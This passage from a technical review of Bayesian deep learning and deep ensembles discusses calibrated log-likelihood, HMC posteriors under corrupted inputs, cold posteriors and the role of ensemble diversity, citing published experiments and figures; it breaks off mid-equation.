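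In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only at each method's best temperature $T$. Otherwise, a method can lose because of overconfidence that adjusting this one constant would have corrected, and the ranking can be arbitrary. To compute their calibrated log-likelihood, which avoids this problem, they split the test set randomly in half, fit $T$ on one half and score the other, then swap the halves. They average the results over five random splits.

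To put the scores on an intuitive scale, they define the deep ensemble equivalent. For a method $m$ that averages $k$ samples, it is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\big\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{ens}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\big\}$$

$\mathrm{CLL}$ is the mean calibrated log-likelihood. Ashukha and colleagues interpolate between whole ensemble sizes, so the result can be a fraction. These are their figures for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10:

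| Method | Log loss after recalibration, 10 samples | Equivalent, 5 samples | Equivalent, 10 samples | Equivalent, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.125 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variational inference | 0.127 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.122 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.119 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SWAG | 0.105 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The value of 3.3 means that 100 networks drawn from one SWAG Gaussian predicted better than three separately trained networks but not as well as four. More draws would not have added much, since 50 draws already gave 3.1.

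Recalibration makes the single-mode methods look less useful, because a single network with the right temperature did about as well as variational inference and the Laplace approximation. But the ensemble of ten separately trained networks kept its lead, with a log loss of 0.095, better than every other method in the table.

The scale depends on how well the reference ensemble was trained. On the same network and dataset, 100 snapshots from one long training run performed as well as 100 separately trained networks, and so scored 100. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separate networks had not trained for long enough.

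Test-time augmentation is a strong rival to deep ensembles and needs only one trained network. It averages the network's predictions over several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image. On ImageNet, one network with 50 such copies had a log loss of 0.805 after recalibration, the same as ten separately trained networks without augmentation. Ten networks with one random copy each did better, at 0.793.

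These results all come from ordinary test images, because Ashukha and colleagues deliberately left out corrupted and other out-of-distribution inputs. SWAG's deep ensemble equivalent of 3.3 on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that it would match an ensemble of three networks on CIFAR-10-C.

### Why calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble

Averaging the forecasts of two calibrated models can make the result underconfident when the models agree. Suppose each model predicts one of two equally common classes, is right 80% of the time independently of the other, and always assigns its prediction a probability of 0.8. They agree on 68% of inputs and are both right on 64%, so when they agree they are right $0.64/0.68=94\%$ of the time, but their average confidence is still 0.8. When they disagree, the average gives each class a probability of 0.5, which is correct.

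Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version for two classes. They define a score $\mathrm{DC}$ that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For $M$ models with equal weight,

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{i}\mathrm{DC}(p_i)-\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big]$$

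The last term is never negative and grows as the members disagree more. So if calibrated members disagree at all, the score of their average is negative.

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
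| Ensemble of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, recalibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Recalibrating after averaging the members gave the best log loss, while recalibrating the members first made the ensemble worse than not recalibrating at all. Rahaman and Thiery also found that SWAG and dropout averages had higher calibration errors than their individual samples when the networks were trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images. This supports Jordahn and colleagues' explanation of why large Bayesian ensembles are underconfident.

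Recalibration may not carry over to shifted data, because temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. Engineers fit that temperature on ordinary validation images to bring average confidence close to accuracy. If heavy blur then lowers accuracy more than confidence, the model will be overconfident. In Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, temperature scaling gave low calibration error under mild corruption but much higher error under strong corruption.

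Recalibrating an ensemble could also make it too confident on badly degraded images. If the ensemble is underconfident on ordinary data, the fitted temperature will be below 1, which raises its confidence on every input.

In one experiment, recalibration on clean data did help under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup and tested on images with added noise. Recalibration cut the ensemble's calibration error from 0.151 to 0.017 and its log loss from 1.145 to 1.059. But the shift was mild, with accuracy falling from about 70% on clean images to about 65%. The ensemble was also so underconfident before recalibration that raising its confidence still helped on the noisy images.

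### What each method costs

The table compares costs for the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, mostly with Ashukha and colleagues' settings. $P$ is the number of weights in one network. The MultiSWAG row is calculated from five times the costs of SWAG and 20 draws from each Gaussian, the number Wilson and Izmailov used.

| Method | Training | Stored numbers | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
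| Deep ensemble, five members | five runs, 1,500 epochs | $5P$ | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one run, 400 epochs | $P$ | one per sample |
| Variational inference | one run, 400 epochs | $2P$ | one per sample |
| SWAG, 20 directions | one run plus further epochs | $22P$ | one per sample |
| MultiSWAG, five Gaussians | five SWAG runs | $110P$ | 100 |

For a network with $P$ weights, SWAG stores a mean and a variance for each weight, plus 20 directions, or $22P$ numbers in total. An engineer could instead draw a fixed set of networks once and store only those, which takes $P$ numbers per network. That would also avoid recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics for new draws.

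The best method depends on whether forward passes or training time is limited. With five forward passes per image on CIFAR-10, the five-member ensemble is clearly best. SWAG is equivalent to an ensemble of 1.8 networks, dropout to 1.2 and variational inference to 1.0. If training is instead limited to 500 epochs and forward passes are unlimited, there isn't time to train a second ordinary network, because each takes 300 epochs. SWAG can use the remaining 200 epochs to record weights, and with 100 draws it is equivalent to 3.3 networks, compared with 1.4 for both dropout and variational inference.

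Either method can need less total computation, depending on the number of predictions. On CIFAR-100, 50 SWAG draws from the same architecture performed as well as an ensemble of 5.7 networks, slightly better than a five-member ensemble. Suppose SWAG trains for 500 epochs and training on an image takes as much computation as three forward passes. With 50,000 training images, training takes the equivalent of 225 million forward passes for the five-member ensemble and 75 million for SWAG. SWAG saves 150 million passes in training but needs 45 more for each prediction, so it uses less computation overall up to about 3.3 million predictions, and the ensemble uses less beyond that.

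Ashukha and colleagues found the same trade-off with methods that save several networks from one training run. On the CIFAR datasets, these methods matched a deep ensemble with a fifth to a half of the training epochs, but could need up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions.

In the 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues gave dropout far more forward passes than the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a shortage of passes doesn't explain why dropout did worse than the ensemble. The ensemble did, however, use ten training runs, while dropout used one.

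## Whether a more accurate posterior helps under shift

The Bayesian methods in these comparisons all approximate the posterior, so their defenders can blame a poor result on the approximation. If they are right, a more accurate posterior should predict better under shift. HMC makes this testable because its samples come from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reports that averaging predictions over the HMC samples beat a large deep ensemble on ordinary test images but did worse than a single network on heavily corrupted ones.

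### HMC on CIFAR-10

The four researchers used a 20-layer residual network and 512 TPU chips. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, with a version that treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the usual random cropping and flipping of training images, because it would have made the energy itself random, with no clear interpretation as a likelihood. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, a number that divides evenly among the chips, and trained the rival methods on the same images.

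The team ran three chains from different random starts, and each new sample took 70,248 small steps. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks to average. The whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training, compared with 25,000 epochs for the 50-member deep ensemble.

On ordinary test data, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. It was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting images from other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 for house numbers, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector did better than either, with 0.882 for CIFAR-100 and 0.991 for house numbers.

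HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but less accurate on CIFAR-10-C, with the same 16 corruptions that Ovadia and colleagues had used. HMC's accuracy fell from 89.6% on ordinary images to an average of 70.9% on the corrupted ones. The ensemble's fell from 88.5% to 77.0%, and a single network's from 83.4% to 71.0%. HMC lost about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 for each of the others. At high corruption strengths, the single network was more accurate than the average of 720 HMC samples. The gap was largest for pixelation, where HMC had 44% accuracy at the highest strength and the single network had 69%. The results for calibration error were mixed.

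A single HMC sample performs worse than a trained network, because most of the posterior mass lies away from the peak. On ordinary images, averaging the predictions of many samples more than makes up for this. The team tested whether this holds under noise, using a small network on MNIST. At a noise level where an ordinarily trained network had nearly 60% accuracy, a single HMC sample had only about 20%, and averaging no longer closed the gap.

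### An input that is always zero

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation of why the samples are so fragile in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. It starts from inputs that never vary in the training data, such as the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black (zero) in every training image.

Take one such pixel with value $x$, and let $w$ be the weight that connects it to a hidden unit. The unit receives $a+wx$, where $a$ is the contribution of everything else. In training $x=0$, so $wx=0$ and the likelihood is the same for every value of $w$. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $\theta'$, Bayes' rule gives

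$$p(w,\theta'\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,p(w)$$

The data appear only in the factor for $\theta'$, so the posterior of $w$ equals its prior. Each posterior sample therefore contains a new random value for $w$.

Ordinary training treats the same weight very differently. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to $w$ contains the factor $x$, so it is zero on every training image. Only the penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, still acts. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each update is

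$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

and $w$ shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that noise gives the pixel a value $c$ at test time. The trained network multiplies $c$ by zero, so the noise has no effect. A posterior sample adds $wc$, a random shift with standard deviation $\alpha c$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With $K$ such pixels, the total shift has standard deviation $s=\alpha c\sqrt K$. Izmailov and Nicholson's team used $\alpha=0.1$ on MNIST. If 100 border pixels each take the value 3, then $s=0.1\times3\times10=3$, which could easily exceed the signal from the digit.

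A linear model would keep the same mean prediction, because its output contains the term $wc$ and the posterior mean of $w$ is zero. Only the variance would grow, by $\alpha^2c^2$ for each pixel. One would want a Bayesian method to become less certain in this way without changing its best guess.

The shifts need not cancel in a neural network. Its hidden units commonly apply a rectifier, which outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. Averaged over the random shift $\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2)$, the unit's output is

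$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,a+\xi)\big]=a\,\Phi(a/s)+s\,\varphi(a/s)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian. With $a=1$ and $s=3$, the average output is 1.76 instead of 1. A unit with $a=-1$, which should be silent, has an average output of 0.76. The rectifier cuts off the negative shifts and passes on the positive ones, so later layers receive signals that they did not receive in training.

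Izmailov and colleagues also prove that when $c$, and so the shift, is large enough, the class that a sampled network predicts depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded and that the random signal on its own would clearly favour one class. Averaging many such networks can lower the confidence of the prediction, but it can't recover information about the image that none of them used.

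### Linear relations among inputs

Constant zeros are rare outside MNIST, and engineers can easily remove them. But the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit is

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

The last term is zero on every training image because the two pixels are equal, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. With an independent Gaussian prior of equal variance on each weight, the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior spread, while weight decay makes the two weights equal. If noise makes the pixels differ at test time, each posterior sample adds a random multiple of the difference between the pixels.

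More generally, this argument applies to any direction in input space along which the training images do not vary. Convolutional layers share their weights across the image, so a few black corners are harmless. But each filter is applied to small patches, and the problem returns if all patches satisfy the same linear relation. It can also occur deeper in the network, where a hidden unit that outputs zero on all training data has the same effect as a black pixel.

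Izmailov and colleagues tested this account on MNIST. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the directions with little variation, the HMC weights had almost exactly the prior's distribution, while the trained network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC but hardly affected the trained network. Noise along the 50 with the most variation affected both about equally. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because noise hurt HMC more than the trained network only in the directions where the mechanism would apply.

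An experiment on ordinary, non-Bayesian networks supports the same conclusion. The networks were trained without weight decay from starting weights of different sizes. Without weight decay, a weight on an unused input stays at its random starting value. Networks with smaller starting weights were more robust to most corruptions. Small starting weights thus partly protect an ordinary network, which may be why removing weight decay did little harm at the usual starting sizes.

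If this mechanism is right, a Bayesian neural network should also do poorly without distribution shift when there are too few training examples to constrain the weights. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set, while a single trained network reached 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

Some corruptions break these relations more than others. Adding noise breaks nearly all of them, while moving a digit sideways barely changes the small patches that a convolutional filter processes. On corrupted MNIST, HMC did best on shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared digits and very poorly on noisy ones. On CIFAR-10-C, a small convolutional network also did worst on noise. HMC beat the deep ensemble on ordinary images but did worse than a single network on most corruptions.

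Izmailov and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, another collection of photographs with nine of the same classes. HMC was more accurate than the single network there but much less accurate than the ensemble. When they trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and tested it on house numbers, HMC's accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than that of both the single network and the ensemble.

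### Why cruder approximations are safer

Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout all leave out the part of the posterior that causes the damage. Weight decay protects each member of a deep ensemble in the way described above. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, after decay has shrunk the unused ones, so the Gaussian gives those weights little spread. Monte Carlo dropout uses parts of one trained network.

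The independence assumption in mean-field variational inference gives some protection under shift. In the example of the two equal pixels, suppose the weights must sum to about 1 to fit the data. The true posterior then includes pairs such as 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 1.4 and −0.4. A mean-field Gaussian draws the two weights independently, so it can keep their sum near 1 only by keeping each in a narrow range, which also limits their difference. Independence does not help with an input that is always zero in the training data, because the best Gaussian for its weight is the prior.

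The results for a small fully connected network on MNIST roughly fit this account:

| Test images | Single network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
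| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Variational inference was more accurate than HMC on every corruption, although it approximates the posterior less well. The difference was large for noise and brightness and close to zero for blur and scale. Variational inference was also more accurate than the single network on three of the six corruptions, which the argument about unused weights does not explain.

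### Priors that depend on the training inputs

If the damage comes from prior spread in directions that the data leave unconstrained, a better prior should reduce it. Changing the shape of the prior was not enough. Izmailov and colleagues tried several families with lighter and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and none of them made HMC match a single network on all corruptions. They therefore proposed a prior for the first layer that depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

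$$p(w)=\mathcal N\big(0,\;\kappa\Sigma+\epsilon I\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have prior variance $\kappa\sigma^2+\epsilon$. If the inputs never vary in that direction, the prior variance is just $\epsilon$, so posterior samples have weights close to zero there. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, so the researchers regard it as a legitimate prior for a model that predicts labels from inputs.

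This prior improved HMC's accuracy on most corruptions for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, most clearly on noise and on images from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior was the only variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and calibration error. But it was still less accurate than a single network on images with altered contrast.

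The results were more mixed for the convolutional network on MNIST. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, but did not improve significantly on images with added brightness or fog, and fell slightly on images with a stripe. Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by $c$, the output of a convolutional filter shifts by $c$ times the sum of its weights, which can make the ReLU after it output zero at every position. A second prior, which pushes that sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

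Each of these priors fixes a weakness the researchers had already identified, and a different shift may need a different fix. They showed this by adding ten pixels that revealed the correct label to the MNIST training images, then testing on images without that clue. The covariance prior gave a fully connected network a log-likelihood of −1.15, compared with −0.60 for an ordinary Gaussian prior and −0.53 for a deep ensemble. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them.

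These experiments used small networks because HMC is slow even on those. A chain of 100 iterations for the CIFAR-10 network took about two hours on eight graphics processors. Izmailov and colleagues expect their explanation to apply to deeper networks, since the 20-layer network was also most vulnerable to noise and blur. However, they did not repeat the tests on specific directions with that network.

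### Cold posteriors

Another proposed repair is to sharpen the posterior. A tempered posterior is

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;\big(p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}$$

A tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior at temperature $T=1$ and is called cold when $T$ is below 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues argued in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and film reviews, averaging predictions over the posterior at $T=1$ did worse than using a single ordinary network, and lowering the temperature helped a great deal. Bayes' rule prescribes $T=1$, so if another value predicts better, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

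The HMC experiments in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* did not show the effect. On film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of six temperatures between 0.03 and 10. To find out why the earlier results differed, the team ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Log loss, $T=1$ | Log loss, $T=0.1$ |
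|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

A cold posterior helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, with every normalisation tested. The likely reason is that cropped and flipped copies act as extra data, while the likelihood still counts each image once. The posterior is then too wide, and a lower temperature narrows it. Cold posteriors still matter in practice, because engineers normally use augmentation and the best result in the table combines it with a low temperature.

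Aitchison gave a different explanation in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), based on how people curate datasets. Suppose they keep an image only if $S$ independent labellers agree on its class. If each labeller chooses class $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, they all choose it with probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)^S$. The correct likelihood then has an exponent of $S$, and the usual one understates how much each label reveals. A colder posterior partly corrects for this. (The argument concerns only the likelihood, whereas the formula above also sharpens the prior.)

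The experiments with and without augmentation are evidence against curation as the main cause of the cold posterior's benefit, at least on CIFAR-10. Both used the same curated images, so a benefit from curation should have remained when the team turned augmentation off. Instead, the cold posterior did worse. However, the sampler was only approximate, and its errors may depend on the temperature.

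Tempering might help under distribution shift even if $T=1$ is best on ordinary data. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, tempering reduces the variance of an unused weight to $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.01$, the weight's standard deviation is a tenth of the original, so noise on the corresponding input reduces accuracy much less. In the HMC team's MNIST test with added noise, lowering $T$ to 0.001 made HMC about as accurate as ordinary training. The team expected similar gains on CIFAR-10-C but left this to later work.

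Izmailov and colleagues tested a tempered posterior on CIFAR-10-C, using their smaller network at $T=0.01$. Accuracy improved on noise, but the gain across all corruptions was marginal, and accuracy on ordinary images fell significantly. On corrupted MNIST, tempering helped with some kinds of noise but hurt with brightness and stripes. Tempering is therefore only a partial remedy. It is also a poor argument for Bayesian averaging, because as $T$ approaches zero, the tempered posterior concentrates at its peak, which is the target of ordinary training.

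### Closeness to HMC and robustness

Researchers have also used the HMC samples to measure how faithfully cheaper methods reproduce the Bayesian model average. One measure is agreement, the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Another is total variation, which compares all the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{k}\big|\hat p(k\mid x_i)-p(k\mid x_i)\big|$$

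Here $\hat p$ is HMC's prediction and $p$ is the other method's. Total variation is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they never give probability to the same class.

Wilson and Izmailov helped organise a competition at NeurIPS 2021 to match HMC's predictions as closely as possible. Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues report in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) that, of the hundreds of submissions, the winning entries all covered several modes. They conclude that covering several modes matters, and that a deep ensemble should not count as a non-Bayesian alternative to single-mode methods.

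Shen and colleagues, who won with an early version of their optimiser IVON, list the top three scores. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of IVON networks agreed with HMC on 78.7% of images, with a total variation of 0.198. The runner-up, which combined SWAG and SGLD, had 77.8% and 0.219, and a sequential anchored ensemble had 77.3% and 0.210. On medical images, however, the runner-up agreed with HMC slightly more often than the winner, at 89.0% against 88.4%.

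These scores measure how closely the entries match HMC, so a high score doesn't mean that an entry predicts well under shift. The organisers justified the contest by arguing that correct approximate inference should make models more reliable and accurate in many real settings. The HMC results on CIFAR-10-C are evidence against that expectation for corrupted images.

Seligmann and colleagues used the same HMC samples to measure total variation on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and at three strengths of corruption. The ensemble of IVON networks was closest to HMC at every strength, with MultiSWAG just behind. SWAG, dropout and IVON, each around a single solution, were also closer than the deep ensemble, and a single network was furthest away. This weakens Wilson and Izmailov's claim that an ensemble is nearer to the Bayesian average than the usual single-mode methods. In the original HMC study, the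 ensemble was closer than mean-field variational inference, but IVON also fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, so the result evidently depends a great deal on how well researchers fit a single-mode approximation.

None of this establishes that methods closer to HMC are more robust. The original study reports both accuracy and total variation, so we can compare the two directly. The table orders the methods by total variation from HMC on CIFAR-10-C. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined.

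| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 total variation | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| SGLD with momentum, cyclical steps and rescaled gradients | 87.5% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 0.205 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
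| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |

On ordinary images, the rank correlation between closeness to HMC and accuracy across the seven approximations is 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On corrupted images it drops to 0.43, or to 0.09 if the single network is excluded. Seven methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but closeness clearly predicted accuracy much less well under shift. For example, plain SGLD was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10-C but only the fourth closest to HMC.

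The HMC team go further and suggest that matching HMC more closely may reduce robustness, since the two samplers with cyclical steps lost more accuracy under corruption than the simpler ones. The table supports this for only one of the two. The one that also rescales gradients was no closer to HMC than plain SGLD on ordinary images, so its poor result on corrupted images may have another cause.

Using HMC as the standard here is also a problem, because a method that matched it perfectly on CIFAR-10-C would have only about 71% accuracy. Total variation from HMC on corrupted images is useful for studying approximate inference, but accuracy and a proper score on labelled data are better guides for choosing a model. Seligmann and colleagues measure accuracy and calibration directly on shifts from real applications.

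### Whether the chains had converged

All of these comparisons assume that the HMC samples represent the posterior. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised the samples because different chains often make different predictions. The table offers some support for this criticism, since one chain agreed with the other two on 94.0% of ordinary images but only 86.0% of corrupted ones. The deep ensemble agreed with HMC on 79.3% of corrupted images, so much of its disagreement may reflect differences among the HMC chains.

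*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports $\hat R$, a standard convergence check that compares the spread of all chains pooled together with the spread within each chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers about the same range as all of them together. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set had an $\hat R$ below 1.1, as did about 98% on the film reviews. Most of the weights also had a small $\hat R$, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

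The team concede that nobody can guarantee such a sampler has converged, because it may never find a region that holds most of the posterior. They argue that predictions matter more than weights, and say they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions. This last claim is a little too strong, since 9% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 missed the usual convergence threshold. They also found that two or three chains did only slightly better than one for the same total computation, which suggests that separate chains were not finding very different solutions.

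Incomplete convergence could still explain HMC's poor robustness if a longer run would have found better networks. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 1,200. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38% on images with a stripe but stayed at about 23% on images with added brightness. The experiment used a fully connected network, and drawing more samples from one region can't rule out a better region elsewhere.

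The derivation about unused inputs is a stronger reply because it concerns the exact posterior and does not depend on any sampler. Running a sampler longer would only reproduce the prior's spread in the unused weights more accurately, and the network would still be vulnerable when those inputs changed.

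## Whether diversity explains the advantage of ensembles

HMC approximated the posterior more closely than any other method but still did worse than a deep ensemble on corrupted images, so a closer approximation can't explain why ensembles do better there. The usual explanation is diversity. Separately trained networks make different mistakes, which partly cancel in the average, whereas samples from around one solution make nearly the same mistakes. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* describes this as a leading explanation for the success of deep ensembles.

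One version of the claim is true by definition. Jensen's inequality lets us write an ensemble's log loss as the mean loss of its members minus a gap:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ens}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal L_m-G,\qquad G\ge 0$$

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) measure diversity by the gap $G$. By that measure, diversity accounts for the whole advantage of any ensemble over its average member. The causal claim worth testing is that making the members more diverse would improve the ensemble and making them less diverse would harm it. The equation isn't enough to test this claim, because a change in training that raises $G$ may also raise the members' losses.

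### Disagreement at equal accuracy

The simplest measure of functional diversity is the share of test inputs on which two networks predict different classes:

$$d(a,b)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_n^{(a)}\neq\hat y_n^{(b)}\big]$$

How often two networks disagree depends heavily on their accuracy. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, since they agree whenever both are right. At 70% accuracy, the limit rises to 60%. Damaging a network's weights at random would lower its accuracy and so make it look more diverse by this measure.

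A fair comparison plots each network's accuracy against its disagreement with an original trained network. Some networks are made from the original by switching off random units, adding Gaussian noise to the weights, or moving within a small subspace of directions. Others are trained from new random starts. In experiments of this kind, none of the usual local sampling methods matched separate training runs in disagreement at a given accuracy. Networks taken from one training path, or from the subspace around it, made similar predictions even when their weights had moved a long way.

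But a local sample may also perform slightly worse than the fully trained network that each separate run produces. We therefore can't tell from the comparison alone how much of the benefit comes from disagreement.

### Moving the weights without changing the function

Distance between weights is a poor guide to diversity. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,u_1x)+v_2\max(0,u_2x)$$

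If the first unit has weights $(u_1,v_1)=(1,3)$ and the second has $(u_2,v_2)=(-2,1)$, the output is 3 at $x=1$ and 2 at $x=-1$. Swapping the two units changes the full list of weights from $(1,3,-2,1)$ to $(-2,1,1,3)$. The new weights are $\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$ away from the old ones, further than the old ones are from zero, but every output is the same. Averaging the two networks' predictions therefore gives the same predictions as either network alone.

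The network halfway between them, $(-0.5,2,-0.5,2)$, outputs 0 at $x=1$ instead of 3. If only the original function fits the training data, the posterior will have two separate peaks that represent it. The units in a hidden layer of ten can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and the numbers of orderings for different layers multiply.

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) shows that the posterior is a mixture in which all these orderings of the hidden units have equal weight. As an illustration, it plots the output weights of 10,000 trained networks with two hidden units each. The plot is nearly symmetrical, and its main peak appears twice. A sampler that visited every reordered copy would make the same predictions as one that visited a single copy. The number of modes is therefore a poor guide to how much averaging over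 them can help.

Rescaling has a similar effect. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one leaves the function unchanged, so the first unit above could equally have weights $(2,1.5)$. Weight decay penalizes some scalings more than others, since that unit's squared weights sum to 10 in the original and 6.25 in the rescaled version. Laurent and colleagues prove that exactly one scaling minimizes the total, but the small networks they trained with weight decay never reached it.

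These symmetries raise the possibility that the members of a deep ensemble are rearranged copies of each other. Laurent and colleagues tested this with 1,000 18-layer residual networks trained separately on CIFAR-100. They compared pairs of networks by their mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$\mathrm{MI}(x)=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_m p_m(x)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_m H\big(p_m(x)\big)$$

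The diversity measure is zero when all members give the same probabilities. On ordinary test images, diversity was very similar across pairs of networks, and no pair showed signs of having learned the same function. Diversity varied more on images of house numbers. A pair's diversity on familiar images did not predict its diversity on unfamiliar ones, so diversity on a validation set may be a poor guide to diversity under shift.

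The boundary between one mode and several is also not sharp. Laurent and colleagues cite earlier work that found narrow paths of low loss between the solutions of separate runs. Since separately trained networks predict differently, a single connected region can contain functionally different solutions. The HMC runs on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, as several chains predicted only slightly better than one for the same computation. The benefit of averaging depends on whether a method reaches those different functions, and methods that stay close to one set of weights mostly don't.

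### Pushing members apart during training

Abe and colleagues tested the causal claim by changing diversity on purpose. They trained the members of each ensemble together on the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ens}}+(1+\gamma)\,G$$

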